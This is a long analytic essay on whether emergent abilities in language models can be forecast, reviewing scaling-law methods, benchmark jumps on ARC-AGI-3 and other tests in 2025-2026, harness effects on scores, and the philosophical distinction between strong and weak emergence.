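A small model that scores zero on a test may still solve a given problem once in 10,000 attempts. Hu and colleagues measure such rates with a method they call PassUntil. They have the model answer the same question repeatedly until it succeeds once or twice, then divide the number of successes by the number of attempts. If the first success comes on attempt 20,000, the estimated success rate is 1 in 20,000. They give up after 100,000 attempts.

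To extrapolate these rates, they assume that the loss on each token of a correct answer falls towards zero as a power of model size. Adding up the losses over the whole answer gives

−ln P = cN⁻ᵅ

where P is the success rate, N is the number of parameters, and c and α are constants to fit. If we plot the logarithm of −ln P against the logarithm of N, the points should lie on a straight line, which we can extend to larger models.

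For example, suppose −ln P is 10 for a model with 100 million parameters and halves with every tenfold increase in size. The success rate is then 0.005% at 100 million parameters, 0.7% at 1 billion, 8% at 10 billion and 29% at 100 billion. The smallest model would almost certainly score zero on an ordinary test, although it lies on the same line as the others.

Hu and colleagues trained two series of models on different mixtures of code and text. In each series, they used models with 30 million to 1.5 billion parameters to forecast the success rate of one with 2.4 billion. The tests were HumanEval (short programming problems), questions about dates, and naming films from emoji. They fitted either one curve to the average success rate or a separate curve to each question, in which case they averaged the forecasts.

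| Test | Actual success rate | Forecast from one curve | Forecast from separate curves | Relative error of separate curves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, first series | 5.99% | 6.55% | 5.99% | 0.05% |
| HumanEval, second series | 4.28% | 5.19% | 4.40% | 3% |
| Dates, second series | 0.346% | 0.377% | 0.352% | 2% |
| Films from emoji, second series | 0.261% | 0.238% | 0.311% | 19% |

These are good forecasts, though the 0.05% error quoted in the paper's abstract is the smallest of the four. They also extrapolate only a short way. The target model was 1.6 times the size of the largest model used to make the forecasts, and it took about 2.6 times the training compute because larger models in the series were also trained on proportionally more text. No success rate exceeded 6%, so the forecasts covered the beginnings of an ability, not when it would become useful.

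The method worked less well on eight tasks in which a model must pick up an unusual pattern from examples in the prompt. On five of them, success grew faster than the straight line predicts. On the other three, the smallest models failed 100,000 times in a row, so some points on the curve were missing.

Hu and colleagues suggest that improvement may accelerate because a network contains two mechanisms for the same task, and the one that is worse in small models improves faster. They prove that a need for several steps of reasoning does not cause acceleration, at least if each step improves along its own straight line, because the hardest step ends up limiting performance on the whole task.

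Suppose −ln P for the first mechanism is 8 in the smallest model and falls by 10% with each doubling in size, while for the second it starts at 20 and falls by 40%. In the three smallest models, the first mechanism works better, and the success rate rises from 0.03% to 0.15%. Extending that trend to a model 32 times the size of the smallest gives 0.9%. The actual rate is 21%, because the second mechanism has overtaken the first by then, and a forecaster could not have predicted this from the small models' scores.

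A curve based on two mechanisms fitted the five tasks better than a straight line, but it has more constants to adjust, and Hu and colleagues admit that their check of the explanation was superficial. They fitted these curves to existing results and did not use them to forecast. Their method is also unsuitable for multiple-choice tests, because a model that guesses among four options is right a quarter of the time, which hides any small improvement.

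### Bringing the gain forward

Snell and colleagues fine-tune models that still perform at chance on a task, which means training them further on solved examples of it. A fine-tuned model begins to improve at a higher loss than a model that sees only a few examples in its prompt, so the gain comes earlier, and more fine-tuning examples make it come earlier still. By measuring how the turning point moves with the number of examples, they can estimate where it would be without fine-tuning.

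They describe a model's score with a line that is flat and then rises:

score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

Here L is the model's loss, B is the score at chance, A is the slope of the rise and E is the loss at which the rise begins. The next step is to fit E = k(log D)ᵅ + C, where D is the number of fine-tuning examples and k, α and C are constants. Setting D to the small number of examples in an ordinary prompt gives the forecast value of E.

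To test this, they used saved checkpoints of OpenLLaMA, an openly released family of models. They made forecasts from the 3-billion-parameter model and checked them against the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models. On all four benchmarks, the forecast was within 0.1 nats of the true turning point (a nat is the unit of loss when it is calculated with natural logarithms). They then removed the most advanced checkpoints to see how early they could still forecast the turning point within that margin.

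| Benchmark | What it tests | Compute at the gain, as a multiple of compute at the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exam questions in 57 subjects | 4.3 |
| GSM8K | School mathematics in words | 3.9 |
| CoLA | Whether a sentence is grammatical | 2.3 |
| CommonsenseQA | Everyday knowledge | 1.9 |

This is the most direct evidence that someone can forecast the end of a flat stretch using only models from that stretch. But the larger models already existed, and Snell and colleagues compared several versions of their formula on the same four benchmarks, so the errors might be larger on a new task. On GSM8K, one forecast also failed between two that succeeded, probably because of noise.

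A margin of 0.1 nats can also mean a large error in model size. Snell and colleagues applied their method to APPS, a set of hard programming problems on which the largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, scored only 0.16%. They forecast that improvement would begin 0.15 nats below that model's loss. By their conversion, this would take about 325 billion parameters, with a plausible range of 250 to 500 billion. That is 4.6 times the size of the 70-billion-parameter model, and at the same rate an error of 0.1 nats would mean misjudging the size by a factor of nearly three. They had no larger Llama 2 model to check the forecast against.

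The method forecasts only where improvement begins, not how high the score will go. Snell and colleagues don't know why fine-tuning moves the turning point. It might speed up a change inside the network or bring out an ability the network already has. They also suspect the method would work less well for agents, which have to combine many skills, and for models with a different architecture.

### Using models that others have trained

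Few research groups can afford to train a whole family of models to fit one curve. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto instead used about 100 existing models in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024). Developers get very different levels of ability from the same compute, so one scaling law based on compute would not fit all of these models. Ruan and colleagues therefore compare them by their scores on standard benchmarks.

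They began with eight benchmarks and 77 models from 21 families. They used principal component analysis to find the weighted combinations of scores that account for most of the differences between models. One combination, roughly a measure of general ability, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation, and three together accounted for about 97%. Within each family, general ability rose almost linearly with the logarithm of training compute.

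They then use an S-shaped curve to link these measures to the score on a harder task. On this curve, equal steps in ability add equal amounts to the log-odds of success, ln(P/(1 − P)), where P is the success rate. If the log-odds rise from −6 to −4, −2 and 0, the success rate rises from 0.2% to 2%, 12% and 50%. A steady rise in general ability can therefore look like a sudden gain on a particular task.

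Ruan and colleagues report that models weaker than the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 were enough to forecast several emergent abilities in stronger models. They also report that models weaker than GPT-3.5 were enough to forecast how well GPT-4 would work as an agent.

The result for GPT-4 is less of a forecast than it appears, because the curve takes GPT-4's scores on simpler benchmarks as its input, and nobody has those scores until OpenAI has trained the model. Predicting the result before training would also require forecasting the simpler scores from training compute, which is harder, and OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4's training compute. The method is still useful for estimating whether an existing model is likely to do well on an expensive test without running it.

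An S-shaped curve is also hard to extrapolate from its flat part, because many curves that rise in different places fit that part about equally well. Having many models helps, since some will probably be near the start of the rise. Ruan and colleagues also published their fitted curves and promised to score them against later models, a stricter test than holding back existing models from the fit.

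### When a better answer does not raise the score

To predict a model's score on a multiple-choice test, a forecaster has to predict the probabilities of the wrong options as well as the right one, because the model earns credit only if the right option is more probable than every wrong one. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) analyse this problem in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*

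In the invented example below, four models of increasing size answer one question with four options. The options' probabilities don't add up to 1 because a language model also gives some probability to other text.

| Model | Right option | Most probable wrong option | Other two options, each | Right option's share of the four | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 29% | 0 |
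| 2 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.03 | 32% | 0 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 38% | 0 |
| 4 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 47% | 1 |

From model 1 to model 3, the probability of the right option increases 15-fold, but the score stays at zero. The score changes at model 4, after a much smaller rise in that probability, because the probability of the wrong option has fallen. Someone who tracked only the right option's probability could not have predicted when the score would change.

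Schaeffer and colleagues looked for this effect in five families of models and twelve benchmarks. For each question, they calculated the correlation between the models' results and their training compute. On a set of science questions called ARC Challenge, the correlation for the logarithm of the correct option's probability was above 0.75 on about 90% of questions. When they divided that probability by the total for all the options, as in the table's share column, the correlation exceeded 0.75 on only about 40% of questions, and accuracy correlated with compute even less.

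The Brier score is continuous, but it did not restore predictability because it also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options. A smooth score therefore doesn't by itself make an ability predictable. Averaging over many questions doesn't reliably help either. Moving probability from one wrong option to another changes the score only if one of them was competing with the right answer, so the effects of these shifts may not cancel out.

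Schaeffer and colleagues propose separately forecasting the probability a model gives to each wrong option on each question. This may be possible because the probabilities of right and wrong options tend to rise together. But for a given probability of the right option, the probability of the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude. Schaeffer and colleagues explain why forecasts of multiple-choice performance go wrong, but their evidence consists of correlations in existing models, and they do not show that including the wrong options would make those forecasts accurate.

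### How often task scores follow a curve

Forecasters can choose which tasks to report, so successful examples don't show how often a method works. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, sorted all 46 tasks from an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues according to how scores changed as the loss fell. On only 18 tasks (39%) did scores improve smoothly enough to follow the expected curve. On the other 28, scores got worse, rose and fell, jumped, were very noisy or showed no trend.

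The 39% figure describes one set of experiments, not all abilities. Some of the irregularity came from how the experiments were set up. When Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks that also appeared in a second study, performance on CommonsenseQA rose and fell in one study and followed a clean curve in the other. The studies differed in details such as the number of answer options. BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in the second study, but only because that study's models covered too narrow a range of loss.

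Even the choice of text for measuring loss can change the forecast. Gadre and colleagues had trained models on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama. When Lourie and colleagues measured loss on C4, the RedPajama models seemed to improve sooner on a test of answering questions in conversation. When they measured the same models' loss on computer code, the C4 models seemed to improve sooner, though the test scores had not changed.

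Lourie and colleagues think that better methods might overcome some of these failures, and they recommend checking that a task scales predictably before relying on a forecast. This advice is sensible but hard to follow for a sudden gain, because while every model scores at chance, a task that will soon improve looks the same as one that won't.

Average performance over many tasks is easier to forecast than performance on a single task. Schaeffer and colleagues note that Gadre and colleagues found clearer trends when they combined dozens of benchmarks. A developer can use such a forecast to judge whether the next model will be better overall, but not whether it will be able to do a particular task.

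### Forecasting within a training run

A developer who is already training a model may want the run to provide warning of a sudden gain. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tested whether the emergence of induction heads could be forecast this way. The precursor was the formation of an earlier head that attends to the previous token, which induction heads rely on.

Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers on an invented language, with the same configuration but different seeds. The ability to continue repeated sequences appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400. In each run, the precursor crossed a fixed threshold before the ability appeared, by a median of 975 steps. Runs in which the precursor crossed earlier also tended to gain the ability earlier, with a Spearman correlation of 0.977 (1 means the two rankings are identical).

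A rule based on the training loss ranked the runs equally well, but its median lead was only 50 steps, so it mostly detected the change as it happened. Howe therefore argues that forecasters should always report the lead as well as the correlation.

Howe used half of the runs to set a forecast interval about 300 steps wide, which contained the true step in all 15 of the other runs. Ignoring the precursor and always guessing the middle of the range could have given an error of up to 875 steps. Howe then tested the rule on new runs without changing it, and it was right in 10 out of 10 runs with a wider model and 9 out of 10 with a different invented language.

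Howe also checked for false alarms, which studies of early warnings often leave out. The precursor gave none in 15 further runs where the ability could not form because the text contained no repetition or the network had only one layer. But in that language, attending to the previous token helped the network little unless sequences repeated. Howe then designed a language in which the previous token was useful even without repetition. The precursor now formed even when the ability was blocked, giving a false alarm in all 10 blocked runs.

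The fix was to raise the alarm only if the model had also become slightly better at copying by the same check. This rule gave no false alarms in the 10 blocked runs. It perfectly ranked the 10 runs where the ability formed, with a median lead of 1,900 steps. So the precursor was necessary but not sufficient for the ability, and a forecaster who knew of only one use for the earlier head would have trusted it too much.

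The fixed lead also turned out to depend on the training settings. When Howe halved the learning rate, the gap between precursor and ability became 2.3 times longer, and halving the number of examples per step had about the same effect. Across 80 runs, the ability appeared at roughly 1.19 times the step number of the alarm. In all five runs of a new test, it appeared within the interval from 1.11 to 1.36 times that number.

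This rule adapts to slower or faster training, but it is much less precise. In the original 30 runs, a typical alarm came at about step 5,500, giving an interval from about 6,100 to 7,500. That interval covers roughly three-quarters of the range in which the ability appeared, so the forecast adds fairly little for a developer who has already trained several similar models.

Howe's paper is a single-author preprint. Howe ran the experiments on one graphics card and recorded the predictions in the project's own public repository instead of with a third party. The paper covers one ability in very small networks, and researchers had already worked out the mechanism. Howe says the results do not establish that the method works for frontier models, whose developers usually have just one training run and no blocked runs for comparison.

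### Abilities that nobody has listed

Every forecast of a specific ability described here required someone to name the ability first. Hu and colleagues needed a way to check the answers from repeated sampling, and Snell and colleagues needed solved examples for fine-tuning. Ruan and colleagues needed scores on the task from weaker models. Howe needed to know which mechanism forms first, and nobody knows this for most of the abilities that worry developers.

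Even after training, people find only the abilities they test for. OpenAI noticed the jump in GPT-3's addition because it tested the model on sums. Researchers are less likely to miss something important if they test more tasks, as the contributors to BIG-Bench did, but they can't extrapolate scores on a task that nobody has written. Forecasts of loss or average scores avoid this problem, but they don't show which abilities will improve.

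A signal that needs no labelled answers might eventually warn of a change that nobody has named. Howe tried one on networks that grok, and at first it seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning. In a follow-up test it gave false alarms, and it turned out to be detecting mostly Howe's own changes to the training.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that the link Du and colleagues observed between loss and ability also holds across different architectures, provided the training data stay the same. Lourie and colleagues' 2026 paper relies on this finding, which may help with forecasting in a limited way. A developer could study an existing model to learn what a cheaper one with the same loss will do, including things nobody thought to test when the first model came out. But this method can't show what a model will do at a loss lower than any achieved so far, which is where a developer would most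 want to know about new abilities.

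## How sudden were the capability gains of 2025 and 2026?

The gains were very sudden on some tests and fairly steady on average. Between March and September 2026, the best official score on a set of puzzle games called ARC-AGI-3 rose from 0.5% to 62.7%. Over the same six months, an index that combines many tests rose at about the pace it had kept since late 2024. "Sudden" here refers to calendar time, and scale may also have changed a lot during a few months of large gains.

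### Releases differ in more than size

A scaling plot compares models of different sizes that one developer trained in much the same way. Two commercial releases a few months apart can differ in size, data, training method, developer, and how long the model reasons before it answers. Developers seldom publish enough to separate the effects of these differences. So a jump in score between two releases doesn't show that increasing the older model's size alone would have caused a jump.

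In each task of ARC-AGI-1, an earlier test in the same series, the model sees a few pairs of coloured grids and has to work out the rule that turns one grid into the other. Willison (2024) quotes the test's designer, François Chollet, who wrote in December 2024 that scores had taken four years to rise from 0% with GPT-3 to 5% with GPT-4o. OpenAI's o3 then scored 75.7%, and 87.5% in a version that used 172 times as much compute.

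o3 was an early reasoning model, which means that it works through a problem at length before it answers. OpenAI had also trained it on the test's public examples. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), models without such reasoning still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026. The jump therefore probably came from the new method, and nobody would have found it by plotting GPT-3's successors by size.

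Release schedules can also create jumps. If a model improves by five points a month in-house and its developer releases a version every six months, the public sees steps of 30 points.

### An index that rises steadily

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Globaia, which plots the index, Epoch fits one score per model and estimates each benchmark's difficulty from models tested on several benchmarks. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch set the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Earlier scores can shift by a few points when Epoch refits the index.

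Epoch AI finds that the record on this index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models. The record for models without reasoning rose by 6 points a year. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI dated the acceleration to April 2024 and estimated the rate at about 8 points a year before then and 15 after. In September 2026, Epoch AI gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a score of 167, which was 17 points higher than GPT-5 from 13 months earlier, a gain of about 16 points a year.

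From the start of 2025 to June 2026, no new record on the index beat the previous one by more than 3.2 points, which is less than three months of progress at the usual rate. The index did jump once before that, in December 2024, when OpenAI's o1 scored 142.7. This was about 8 points above the trend for models without reasoning, or about 16 months ahead of it.

A composite can rise steadily while its components jump. Suppose an index averages 20 tests, and each month models go from 0% to 100% on one of them. The average then rises by exactly five points a month. (Michaud and colleagues explain smooth loss curves in much the same way, with many abrupt skills in place of tests.)

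The index predicted ARC-AGI-3 scores poorly. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 came out 15 days apart in July 2026 with nearly equal index scores, 161.1 and 161.6. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, while Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%.

### How ARC-AGI-3 gives a score

In each ARC-AGI-3 game, the model receives a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and chooses an action. Nobody tells it the rules or the goal. The ARC Prize Foundation included a game only if at least two of ten members of the public completed it on their first attempt.

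The score measures efficiency as well as success. For each completed level, the foundation divides the number of actions a typical successful human needed by the number the model needed, and squares the result. A model that takes ten times as many actions as the human gets 1% for the level, and one that takes twice as many gets 25%. In a five-level game, the last level counts five times as much as the first. The total is the average over all the games, and the set used to test commercial models has 55 games.

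A model can therefore complete some levels and still score close to zero. One that finished only the first level in each of four games, as efficiently as the human baseline, would score 0.48%. When the test came out in March 2026, the best score was a similar 0.50%, by Claude Opus 4.6.

A middling score is also ambiguous. A model that completed every level using 1.8 times as many actions as humans would score about 30%, and so would one that matched human efficiency on levels worth 30% of the total weight and failed the rest. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official game logs that the average human tester scored only 48% on the public games.

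### A straight line through three points

Scores of 0.50% in March, 30.16% in July and 62.7% in September look like a steady rise when converted to log-odds, which Ruan and colleagues used to link general ability to performance on particular tasks. The scores become −5.3, −0.8 and +0.5, a gain of about 1.1 a month from March to July and 1.0 a month from July to September. Plotted as percentages, they look flat at first and then climb steeply.

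The log-odds scale stretches differences near zero, so a rise from 0.5% to 1.5% counts as much as one from 38% to 65%. If log-odds track ability, ability was growing evenly throughout.

However, whether the pace looks even depends on which models are included. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8, and GPT-5.6 Sol also belongs in the series. The table shows each new record, with a release date for every model except the first.

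| Model | Date in 2026 | Score | Log-odds | Gain in log-odds per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March (launch of the test) | 0.50% | −5.3 | |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28 May | 1.5% | −4.2 | 0.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 July | 7.8% | −2.5 | 1.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | 30.16% | −0.8 | 3.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | 62.7% | +0.5 | 1.0 |

With five data points, the monthly gain varies more than sixfold. The largest is between the two July releases, one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, so it reflects the gap between the companies more than two weeks of progress.

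A forecaster could not have used the line in time either. Scores were not yet rising in spring, since ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports 0.43% and 0.18% for two models newer than Opus 4.6. Someone who drew a line through the first two records in June would have forecast about 8% for early September, when Astra scored 62.7%.

Log-odds are also best suited to scores that measure the share of tasks solved, and the ARC-AGI-3 score does not measure that. This may matter less than it seems. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a nearly binary pattern in frontier models, which now generally play about as efficiently as a person once they understand how a game works. If so, the score mostly reflects how many levels a model completes, with later levels counting for more.

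The more serious problem is that nobody proposed the log-odds line before the results came in, and three points will fall roughly on a straight line on many scales.

### Other tests, at other speeds

Log-odds rise at different rates on different tests. On ARC-AGI-2, a harder version of the grid puzzles, ARC Prize put the best verified score for a commercial model at 37.6% in December 2025. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports 90.4% the following July. The log-odds therefore rose by about 0.4 a month, well under half the average rate on ARC-AGI-3.

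When Epoch released FrontierMath Tier 4, its set of research-level mathematics problems, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of them. Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026 (OpenAI rounds this to 98%), which is a rise of about 0.5 a month in log-odds. Two scores 14 months apart can't show whether the gain was sudden. The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026) gives one score in between, 82.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, so most of the rise happened before Astra.

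The problem set also changed in June 2026, when Epoch replaced the original 50 problems with a corrected set of 43. Sol's result covers 41 of these, of which it solved 34. The other model's score of 97.6% fits 40 out of 41, which would put the two models six problems apart. Errors in the original set could have caused correct answers to be marked wrong, but they can't explain much of the rise. Even if half of the original problems had been faulty, a model that could solve all the others would have scored 50%, not 5%.

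### After September

By November 2026, the strongest models scored at or near 100% on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Gemini 4 Argon at 97.46% in October and, in November, Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and GPT-6.2 at 100%.

Among the other models released in the same two months, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 5.81%, Inkling 2 Small 2.55% and Muse Spark Open 0.42%. Inkling 2 Small had solved 81.7% of ARC-AGI-2, so it was not a weak model. All the scores from October and November were either above 97% or below 6%.

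These models differ in almost everything, and several in the lower group are small or cheap versions, so this split is hard to compare with the two groups that Zhao and colleagues found when they varied only the random seed. The test set-up may also have widened the gap, because by then ARC Prize was publishing results from two different set-ups.

### The same model on the same day

A language model needs a program called a harness to play a game. The harness sends the model each new frame, passes on its moves and controls how much of the game's history it receives. Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's Standard harness and 99.9% on the same day with another, the Provider Adapter.

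With the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter uses the memory features that the model's developer built. For Astra, the adapter kept the hidden reasoning from one move to the next and summarised the history when it became too long.

The 99.9% came from a run at "high" reasoning effort and the 62.7% from one at "max". At "max" on both harnesses, the same Astra model scored 62.7% on one and 98.6% on the other. The difference is 3.7 in log-odds, which is more than three months of progress at the average rate between March and September.

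OpenAI had found a similar effect in July. The official harness threw away GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves when the record grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the old moves, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much output.

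ARC Prize replied that its official scores leave out provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. The Decoder reports a further dispute over whether ARC Prize tested Sol through an older interface that lacked useful features. If it did, part of the gap between Sol and Opus 5 came from the interface.

Both sides have a point. A common harness is the right way to compare models, but a poor one can hide what a model can already do, much as exact-match scoring hides partly correct answers. Anyone who followed only the official scores in early July would have thought OpenAI's best model could barely play these games.

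Harness effects can also be very uneven. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes a harness that researchers at Duke University built after seeing three of the games. It raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another.

Even so, the rise was real. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. The fair comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%, which is still a very large gain in eight weeks.

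Reasoning effort matters too. With the Standard harness, Astra scored 17.5% at "low" and 62.7% at "max". Oddly, it did better with no reasoning (35.2%) than with a little. ARC Prize had time to test Opus 5 only at "high", where Astra scored 54.8%, so some of the rise from July to September may come from comparing different settings. (Two companies' "high" settings need not involve the same amount of reasoning, either.)

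### How the forecasters did

Forecasters have mostly erred by expecting too little. Some of them missed a jump, but more often they underestimated a steady trend.

In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI experts gave this a probability of 8.6% on average, and superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier tournaments, gave it 2.3%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold standard in July 2025. The forecasters had misjudged the pace, but I would not call this a missed jump, because Google DeepMind's systems had come within a point of gold a year earlier. In 2026 the institute said recent benchmark results suggested that the median expert on its panel was still substantially underestimating progress.

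Someone who extended the trend in Epoch's index for models without reasoning would have predicted a record of about 144 in June 2026, but Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5. Epoch's trend for reasoning models starts about 5 points above the older one in September 2024 and is about 18 points above it by June 2026. So roughly a quarter of the error came from an initial jump and three-quarters from a faster pace afterwards.

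Once the new pace was clear, extrapolating from it worked well. Epoch's trend, fitted to models released up to June 2026, gives 165.3 for early September, with a 90% interval from 162 to 171. Astra, which ARC Prize called a "step-function change", scored 167 on the index, close to the trend's estimate.

The UK government's AI Security Institute tracks the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete, measured by how long a human expert would take. In late 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling about every eight months. Two models exceeded that trend in 2026.

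Two results above a trend line could mean either a single jump or a faster trend. Suppose models can complete one-hour tasks today, and the forecast assumes that this length doubles every eight months. Eight months from now, they should be able to complete two-hour tasks. If the length actually doubles every four months, they will complete four-hour tasks, twice the forecast, without any sudden gain. Results from later models can distinguish the two cases, because they would stay above the old line by a constant factor after a single jump but move further and further above it under a faster trend.

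ARC Prize's own forecast is the clearest example of a failure to predict a sudden gain. Before it launched ARC-AGI-3, the foundation expected AI systems to keep needing many more actions than people, even in games they completed. Within six months, Astra had used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, though with the Provider Adapter harness. The scores available in March were all 0.5% or lower and did not indicate that this would happen.

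## Does the difference between strong and weak emergence matter for forecasting?

The difference matters less for forecasting than the definitions suggest. Strong emergence would prevent anyone from predicting the first case of an ability, but later cases might be easy to predict. If an ability is weakly emergent, someone could in principle compute it in advance, but the computation may take as long as the training run.

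### The case that it matters

ARC Prize did not foresee how quickly models would learn to play its games efficiently. If that ability had been strongly emergent, no forecaster could have done better, even with the complete code, data and seeds for the future models. If it was weakly emergent, those facts were enough to determine it, and the forecast failed because nobody had them or could do the calculation.

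A government deciding which research to fund would want to know whether dangerous abilities are strongly or weakly emergent. If they are strongly emergent, studying the insides of networks will never reveal a new one in advance, and the money would be better spent on preparing for surprises.

Language models' abilities are probably not strongly emergent, and CSET says that definitions of this kind "certainly do not apply to deep learning". This is less encouraging for forecasters than it sounds, because it is easy to overestimate both how much forecasting strong emergence would prevent and how much weak emergence allows.

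### The archangel and the smell of ammonia

Broad imagined a "mathematical archangel" who can do any calculation and see the structure of atoms. If chemistry is mechanistic, so that the properties of compounds follow from the structure of atoms, the archangel could work out that nitrogen and hydrogen form ammonia, that it has three hydrogen atoms for each nitrogen atom, and that it is a gas that dissolves easily in water. He could also predict what it would do to the lining of a nose and to the olfactory nerves. But he could not predict that ammonia would smell of anything, let alone what it would smell like.

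*Brute Facts about Emergence* (Symons, 2018) describes the emergentists as claiming that even an ideal reasoner could not predict such properties "ahead of time". That qualification matters because Broad says the archangel would know the smell of ammonia if someone told him about it or if he had smelled it himself. He could then predict the smell of every other sample, because the law connecting the structure with the smell always holds. Broad thinks people can use a trans-ordinal law for prediction and control just like any other law. The only difference is that they must observe an actual case before they can discover it.

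One case may not help a forecaster much, since the law for silver chloride covers only silver chloride. But Broad adds that chemists can find wider laws by comparing compounds that differ in a single constituent. For example, they know that a certain grouping of carbon, oxygen and hydrogen makes a compound acidic, so they can predict that a new compound with this group will be acidic, even if nobody can derive its acidity from the properties of the separate elements.

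Similarly, Google Research's *Digitizing Smell* (2022) describes a neural network that predicts a molecule's smell from its structure. It predicted a panel's average rating better than the median panellist did, and Google Research expects that it could be used on billions of unknown odorous molecules. The network learned from molecules whose smells people had already described, so its success doesn't refute Broad's claim that smells cannot be deduced from physics. But even if he is right, the smell of a molecule can be predicted fairly well before anyone has smelled it.

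The network predicts only what people say about smells. If human bodies are mechanistic, the archangel could do that too, even for the first sample of ammonia. He could follow the signals from the nose through the brain to the lips and predict that the chemist would say "pungent". He would lack only the knowledge of what ammonia smells like. Knowledge like his would be enough to forecast a language model's test scores, even if the model turns out to be conscious.

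Broad also describes an obstacle that applies to colours, which is that nobody could form the concept of sky-blue without having seen it. We can, however, describe a motion that nobody has witnessed by giving its direction and speed. Abilities are more like motions in this respect, because a researcher can write a test of 40-digit addition before any model can pass it.

### Strong or weak, predictable or not

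In this table, an outcome is predictable if someone could state it beforehand without simulating the case in question.

| | Predictable | Not predictable |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly emergent | The smell of ammonia, for someone who has smelled an earlier sample | The smell of the first sample of ammonia |
| | A ten-by-ten block surviving in the altered Game of Life, for someone who has seen another block survive | The first such block surviving, for someone who knows only the usual rule |
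| Weakly emergent | 2-2 Life spreading, or 3-3 Life collapsing | The step at which the R pentomino stops growing |
| | Most random patterns in the Game of Life quickly producing a glider | Exactly which cells are live at step 100 of 2-2 Life |

Strong and weak emergence each include both predictable and unpredictable cases, so knowing which kind something is doesn't tell us whether we can predict it. For both kinds, the predictable cases are those where people have seen enough similar ones. For example, people learned how ammonia smells by smelling it and how 2-2 Life behaves by watching it.

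Strongly emergent properties can be easier to predict than weakly emergent ones. If the law linking ammonia's chemistry to its smell has no exceptions, smelling one sample is enough to know how all the others smell. The behavior of the R pentomino in the Game of Life is only weakly emergent, yet we would learn almost nothing from watching it for 1,103 steps about a pattern that differs from it by one cell.

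The difference between strong and weak emergence does matter before the first case has been observed. Anyone could learn the fate of the R pentomino by running it, but the archangel could not calculate the smell of ammonia. A forecaster with no earlier cases can therefore predict a weakly emergent property by simulation, but only if the simulation finishes before the event.

### If training has no shortcut

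Meteorologists gain time by simulating a storm because the simulation runs faster than the weather. But simulating a training run exactly means carrying out all the same operations, so the forecaster learns what the trained model can do by creating it.

Computational irreducibility gives a better argument for pessimism than strong emergence does, because it doesn't require new laws of nature. If training is computationally irreducible, nobody can work out what a model will be able to do with a calculation essentially simpler than the training itself. A developer worried about some ability could not rule it out before building a model that might have it.

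The developer could still train the model in isolation and test it before release, so the argument applies only to prediction before training. However, CSET notes that tests can generally show that a model has a capability but not that it lacks one, and that simple techniques discovered later, such as asking the model to think step by step, can greatly improve its performance.

Some training does have a shortcut. Suppose a model has a single weight, w, which starts at 0, and its best value is 3. If each training step moves w one tenth of the remaining distance, then after n steps

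w = 3 − 3 × 0.9ⁿ

The weight after 50 steps is therefore about 2.98, and we can calculate this without working out the first 49. Nobody has a comparable formula for a large language model, whose billions of weights affect one another in nonlinear ways, but this doesn't prove that no such formula exists.

To show that training is irreducible, someone would first have to specify what they want to predict. Predicting whether the finished model can add might not require repeating the whole run, even if predicting every weight would. They would then have to prove that every way of making the prediction takes about as many operations as training does. Bedau could offer no such proof for the R pentomino, a pattern of only five cells, and nobody appears to have given one for the training of a language model.

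Even if someone proved that training could carry out any computation given suitable data, as Conway did for the Game of Life, there could still be a shortcut for predicting the runs that developers carry out in practice. Those runs use ordinary text and similar architectures.

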